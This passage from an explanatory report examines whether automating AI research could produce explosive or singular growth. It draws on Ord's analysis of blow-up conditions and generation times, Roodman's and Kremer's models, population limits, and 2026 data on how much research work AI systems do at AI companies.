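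*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links software research to research in other sectors. Discoveries in one field help the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation advances fast enough.

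That result conflicts with the table for the whole economy, where machines had to take over about 70% of the work. The table uses a single β for all research, while the simulation gives fast-moving fields their own feedback loops and lets them help the slower ones. The simulation relies on the software loop being strong to begin with, and the estimates of r can't show whether it is.

### Time and physical limits

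Training a leading model can take three months or more. A company that needed a full training run for every improvement could not double its efficiency every week. Forethought suggests that it could use part of each gain to shorten its training runs. For example, a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency could let it train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

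Research is also hard to divide among ever more workers. Ho and Whitfill observe that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because some discoveries must come before others. The research equation was designed for economies growing by a few percent a year and does not include this limit.

Eventually r must fall below 1, since there is a limit to what a given chip can do. In practice, how far away that limit is matters more than whether the equation has a singularity. Eth and Davidson doubt that it lies just above human ability. People became capable of science only recently in evolutionary terms, and nothing suggests that they are the most intelligent beings possible.

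Governments could also slow the feedback loop. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but probably only if countries cooperated for a long time, even as training AI became cheaper and the rewards for not cooperating grew.

### What AI systems were doing by late 2026

Machines already do some of the work that produces new ideas. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did under only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

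The second figure is more informative because coding is only one part of research. So far, it implies only a modest speedup. If AI did that 26% instantly and at no cost, and people worked on the rest at their old pace, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast with no substitution between tasks, or about 2.2 times as fast with Tadepalli's central value. These limits leave out the help AI gives people with the other 74%, so the real effect could be larger. The rise from 1% in five months is stronger evidence about capability than about efficiency, which Tadepalli found to be the more likely obstacle.

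By mid-August 2026, OpenAI was recording 3.1 workdays of AI agent running time for every human workday in its research organisation, according to Li and colleagues. This figure doesn't measure effective research labour, because an agent may achieve more or less in a workday than a person does. OpenAI also had more computing power than before, and people still directed the work. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff could complete in hours or days.

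There are also direct examples of machines making discoveries about AI. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did, and an automated pipeline that generated the idea for a machine-learning paper, ran the experiments and wrote it. That paper passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

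Mathematics provides stronger evidence that machines can have important new ideas. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can produce a singularity when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In October, the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It withdrew three a day later after somebody found a sign error.

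These results undermine the objection that AI can only recombine what people already know. They are weaker evidence that AI could restart the feedback loop, because a theorem about fluids doesn't make the next AI model cheaper to run. Computers can also check many proofs quickly, whereas testing a new training method requires an experiment. Researchers also can't estimate β from the number of results alone, because they would need to know how much more effort each further advance takes.

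Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. The wider economy is much further from explosive growth, since world output is nowhere near doubling every three years. A software feedback loop could run for some time before economic growth became explosive, because new medicines, materials and machines would still need trials, factories and approval.

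## Why acceleration can continue without reaching a singularity

The growth law used so far makes the growth rate depend on size raised to a fixed power, B, so any sustained acceleration ends in a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that under other rules growth can speed up forever without ever becoming infinite. His paper is about AI systems that improve AI, but its mathematics applies to any feedback loop, including the one between people and ideas.

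### How long it takes to reach infinity

Ord starts from a more general rule:

dA/dt = v(A)

A is whatever is growing, and v(A) is the speed at which it grows once it has reached size A. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/v(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed of the car. Adding up these times from the starting size A0 to infinity gives the total wait:

T = ∫ dA/v(A), from A0 to ∞

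If growth never stops, a singularity occurs if and only if this total is finite. Ord calls this condition the blow-up condition. For the power law v(A) = s·A^(1+B), the total is finite for every B above 0 and equals the wait derived earlier.

Now let v(A) be k·A·log A, where k is a positive constant. The percentage growth rate is then k·log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But each doubling of A adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas under the power law it multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. The doubling times therefore shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite.

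For example, if A takes 100 years to grow from 2 to 4, the next three doublings take 58, 42 and 32 years. A has doubled once after 100 years, three times after 200, seven times after 300 and 1,023 times after 1,000. This growth is doubly exponential, because the number of doublings itself grows exponentially. After 1,000 years A has more than 300 digits, but it is still finite and remains so at every later date. If B were 1 and the first doubling also took 100 years, A would become infinite after 200 years.

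Few growth rules produce acceleration without a singularity. A·log A does, but A·(log A)² already grows fast enough to produce a singularity. Ord suggests that A·log A could describe a research community of A people in which each person's contribution rises slowly as the community grows, because researchers learn a little from one another. But he adds that duplicated effort, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily change the outcome. He would regard this case as little more than a footnote if growth were perfectly smooth.

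Ronald Lee's 1988 population model, which Kremer adapted, ties the growth rates of population and technology to the logarithms of their levels. Roodman points out that growth in Lee's model is doubly exponential and never reaches a singularity, and that Kremer restored the possibility of one when he rewrote the equations. Both models describe the same feedback loop, so whether they allow a singularity depends on the choice of formula.

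Historical data can't show which formula is right, because the blow-up condition depends on v(A) at every size up to infinity and history covers only a limited range. A rising growth rate doesn't settle the question either. Something that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after is accelerating, but if its growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, its size never becomes infinite.

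### Growth in steps

The equations so far assume that every gain immediately starts producing further gains. In practice, each cycle of the feedback loop takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time.

To see what difference it makes, take v(A) = A², which is the case B = 1, and start from A = 1. Under smooth growth, A equals 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at time 1. If the gains arrive only at the end of each unit of time, the rule becomes

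A → A + A²

and A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. At time 1, when the smooth version is infinite, the stepped version has only reached 2. The last column shows the same rule with steps a tenth as long, each adding a tenth of A².

| Time | Smooth growth | Steps of length 1 | Steps of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 1 | infinite | 2 | 6.1 |
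| 1.5 | none | 2 | about 16,000 |
| 2 | none | 6 | a number with 104 digits |

Neither stepped version ever becomes infinite, because only finitely many steps fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. But the version with short steps stays close to the smooth curve at first and passes 26 million at time 1.6, so a short delay postpones very large values only briefly.

Roodman's example of an economy in which every input grows with output follows the same rule. Inputs of 1, 2, 6 and 42 produce outputs of 1, 4, 36 and 1,764. Roodman says that continuing the calculation by hand would give very large numbers but never infinity, because real innovations take time to spread.

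#### How fast the steps must shrink

A singularity is possible again if the steps get shorter. Ord proves that one occurs if and only if the lengths of all the steps add up to a finite total and A passes every finite level as the steps continue.

Steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, so infinitely many of them fit into that time. Steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. Ord cites a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI systems design faster computers. Each doubling of computer speed halves the time the next one takes. If the first takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

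The size of the gains has little effect on whether a process reaches a singularity. If the steps get shorter fast enough, adding just 1 to A each time produces one. Ord compares two extreme cases, in which the process without a singularity is far more explosive over any period that matters. In that process, the nth step lasts 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years. In the other process, the nth step lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. It reaches a singularity after about a hundred years, but after the first million steps A has risen by only about 14.

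#### Is acceleration without a singularity the default?

Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is "the default" once the model includes generation times. He thinks it very unlikely that any real feedback loop can become arbitrarily short. If the loop has a minimum length, his theorem rules out a singularity.

Growth keeps accelerating if each step adds a rising percentage to A, as in the table. But if each step adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential as soon as the steps stop getting shorter. Ord finds this second case quite plausible for AI. He describes a path on which progress starts out exponential at the speed of human research, accelerates temporarily while machines shorten the loop, settles into a much faster exponential and finally levels off. His argument against a singularity is therefore stronger than his argument that lasting acceleration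 is the normal alternative.

### The limits of human reproduction

A population's generation time is the average age of parents when their children are born, which is a few decades. Children take about that long to grow up and start inventing things. Better technology can help more of them survive, but it can't make them adults in five years.

The 1960 formula gives an infinite population in November 2026. With this delay, a rough calculation gives about 15 billion people, growing by nearly 5% a year. The calculation assumes that the population followed the formula until 1960, and that from then on its growth rate depended on the number of people alive 25 years earlier, because younger people were not yet inventing. It also assumes that growth in 1960 was the same as in the formula.

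Even that is probably faster than people can reproduce, because the highest birth rates would give 5% growth only if nobody died. The American population grew by 2.9% a year in the 1820s, according to figures Roodman cites. Kenya's grew by nearly 4% a year around 1980, which is close to the most that any country has sustained through births. Some Gulf states have grown several times as fast, but mainly through immigration, which can't increase the world's population.

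By early 2002, the 1960 formula required 4% annual growth and gave a population of 7.4 billion. If every country had then matched Kenya's record growth rate and sustained it, the world would have had about 20 billion people in November 2026. The curve would therefore have failed even without falling fertility, which only made it fail sooner.

Human population growth is limited by how many children people can raise, as well as by the length of a generation. If every couple raised eight children to adulthood, the population would quadruple each generation, but the next generation could not grow much faster. Population can therefore grow at most exponentially, as in the fuller version of Kremer's model. In that model, technology can still accelerate if ideas never get harder to find, growing doubly exponentially as in the A·log A case.

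### When discoveries arrive at random

Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each one raises the quality of AI software by a certain percentage, and the better the software, the sooner the next improvement tends to arrive. Quality still becomes infinite only if B is above 0, but the randomness gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one. The range is wider when progress comes in a few large improvements.

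The table uses their illustrative B of 0.39 and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling in four and a half months. The last two columns describe an idealised attempt to detect the acceleration.

| Gain from each improvement | Average months to infinity | Range with 90% probability | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average months left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
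| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

In the detection test, an observer sees when each improvement arrives and must decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The test is easier than the real task because the observer knows how often improvements arrived at the start and exactly how quickly they would speed up if progress were accelerating. Even so, when each improvement doubles quality, the observer needs nine of them, and by then more than 90% of the expected time has passed. Real observers know less, and they see papers and product releases instead of a clean list of improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of observations would be enough to detect it reliably.

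In this model, waiting does not reduce the forecast's percentage uncertainty. If the time left is uncertain by a third at the start, it is still uncertain by a third when only a month is expected to remain.

Uncertainty about B has a larger effect. The wait becomes extremely long as B approaches 0, so the average wait can be infinite even if B is certain to be positive. With one illustrative range of values, the median wait is 17 months, but the wait has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7% chance of exceeding ten.

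#### A fixed delay

The same paper gives a version of Ord's result for smooth growth. Suppose better software takes three months to deploy, so the AI systems doing research are always as good as the best software of three months earlier. The research workforce in any three-month period then depends only on progress made before that period. Because this workforce is already determined and ideas get harder to find, it can make only finite progress in three months. Applying this argument to each period in turn shows that software quality is finite on every date. The result holds for any fixed delay, however short, and also when improvements arrive at random.

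Growth still accelerates. With the illustrative values, the total number of doublings in the long run doubles about every six months. The proof also requires that discoveries feed back through the research workforce only after they are deployed. If some discoveries immediately made others easier, that part of the feedback loop would have no delay and could still produce a singularity.

### Collapse or a change of regime

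Some quantities can become infinite without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the machine becomes perfectly reliable. The machine's success rate, which measures the same improvement, only reaches 100%. The number of people or the total amount of goods produced can't be infinite in any units, so the growth law for those quantities must stop holding at some point.

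Accelerating growth could end in collapse before it reaches a singularity. Roodman simulated an economy in which labour, capital, skills and technology all grow with output, then added natural resources, which sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. With these resources, growth takes off a thousand years earlier than without them. But the larger economy then uses resources faster than sunlight can replace them, and output crashes almost as abruptly as it rose.

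The crash depends on numbers that Roodman chose, and the simulated people keep depleting their resources at the same rate per unit of output. Real people can switch to other sources of energy or clean their water. Roodman treats the result as a sign that this kind of economy is unstable and could move sharply in either direction. His simulations without natural resources support this. In one pair, the economies begin with the same population and differ by only 0.3% in their other inputs. One explodes around 1800, and the other shrinks and never recovers.

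Johansen and Sornette interpret the singularity as a sign that one kind of growth is about to end and another will begin. They fitted accelerating curves to world population, world output and stock market indices, and put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years. They compare the process to a coin spinning on a table. As the coin settles, it rattles faster and faster, and without friction it would make infinitely many rotations in a finite time. Air and contact with the table stop it shortly before that. The frictionless equation is accurate for most of the motion and fails only near the end.

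Johansen and Sornette see the slowdown in population growth after 1970 as the start of the transition, smoothed out because the world is finite, so they don't count it as evidence against the singularity. The slowdown began about 80 years before their critical date, a gap of only 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

The coin example is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the earlier acceleration merely because the formula ends in infinity. But as an account of population, the theory is hard to test, since both faster and slower growth would fit it. It also doesn't predict what comes next, and the paper's scenarios range from a severe and lasting recession to a balance with nature or the settlement of other planets. The date is uncertain too, because a simpler version of the paper's curve puts the population singularity in 2078. Explanations of the demographic transition based on schooling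 and the cost of children account for the slowdown without any critical date.

### How far growth can go before it stops accelerating

A ceiling on the size of the economy makes growth level off. A limit on how much the economy can add each year makes growth linear, and a limit on the percentage growth rate makes it exponential. Any of these limits prevents a singularity, but we can't tell from the type of limit alone how large the economy will be when it starts to matter.

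Accelerating growth covers an enormous range of sizes in a short time, so a formula can be right about most of the increase even if it is wrong about the last few years. Ord notes that a hyperbola will probably stop being accurate sooner than an exponential would, but not necessarily at a smaller size. Roodman's curve for world output becomes infinite in 2047, but he extends it only to 2037, when output reaches $500 trillion. If the curve held until then and failed afterward, output would still have grown to nearly seven times its 2019 level, an average increase of about 11% a year.

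A loop's shortest possible generation time limits how close it can get to its curve. For people, that time is decades. For the loops that might improve AI, generation times range from decades (developing a new way to manufacture chips) to months (training a better model) to seconds (rewriting the instructions and tools around an existing model). Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of the process. The slower loops would then determine the rate of improvement. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, since these determine how long acceleration can last.

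Progress could also be dangerously fast without accelerating. If AI made AI research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, ten years of progress at the human pace would take one year.
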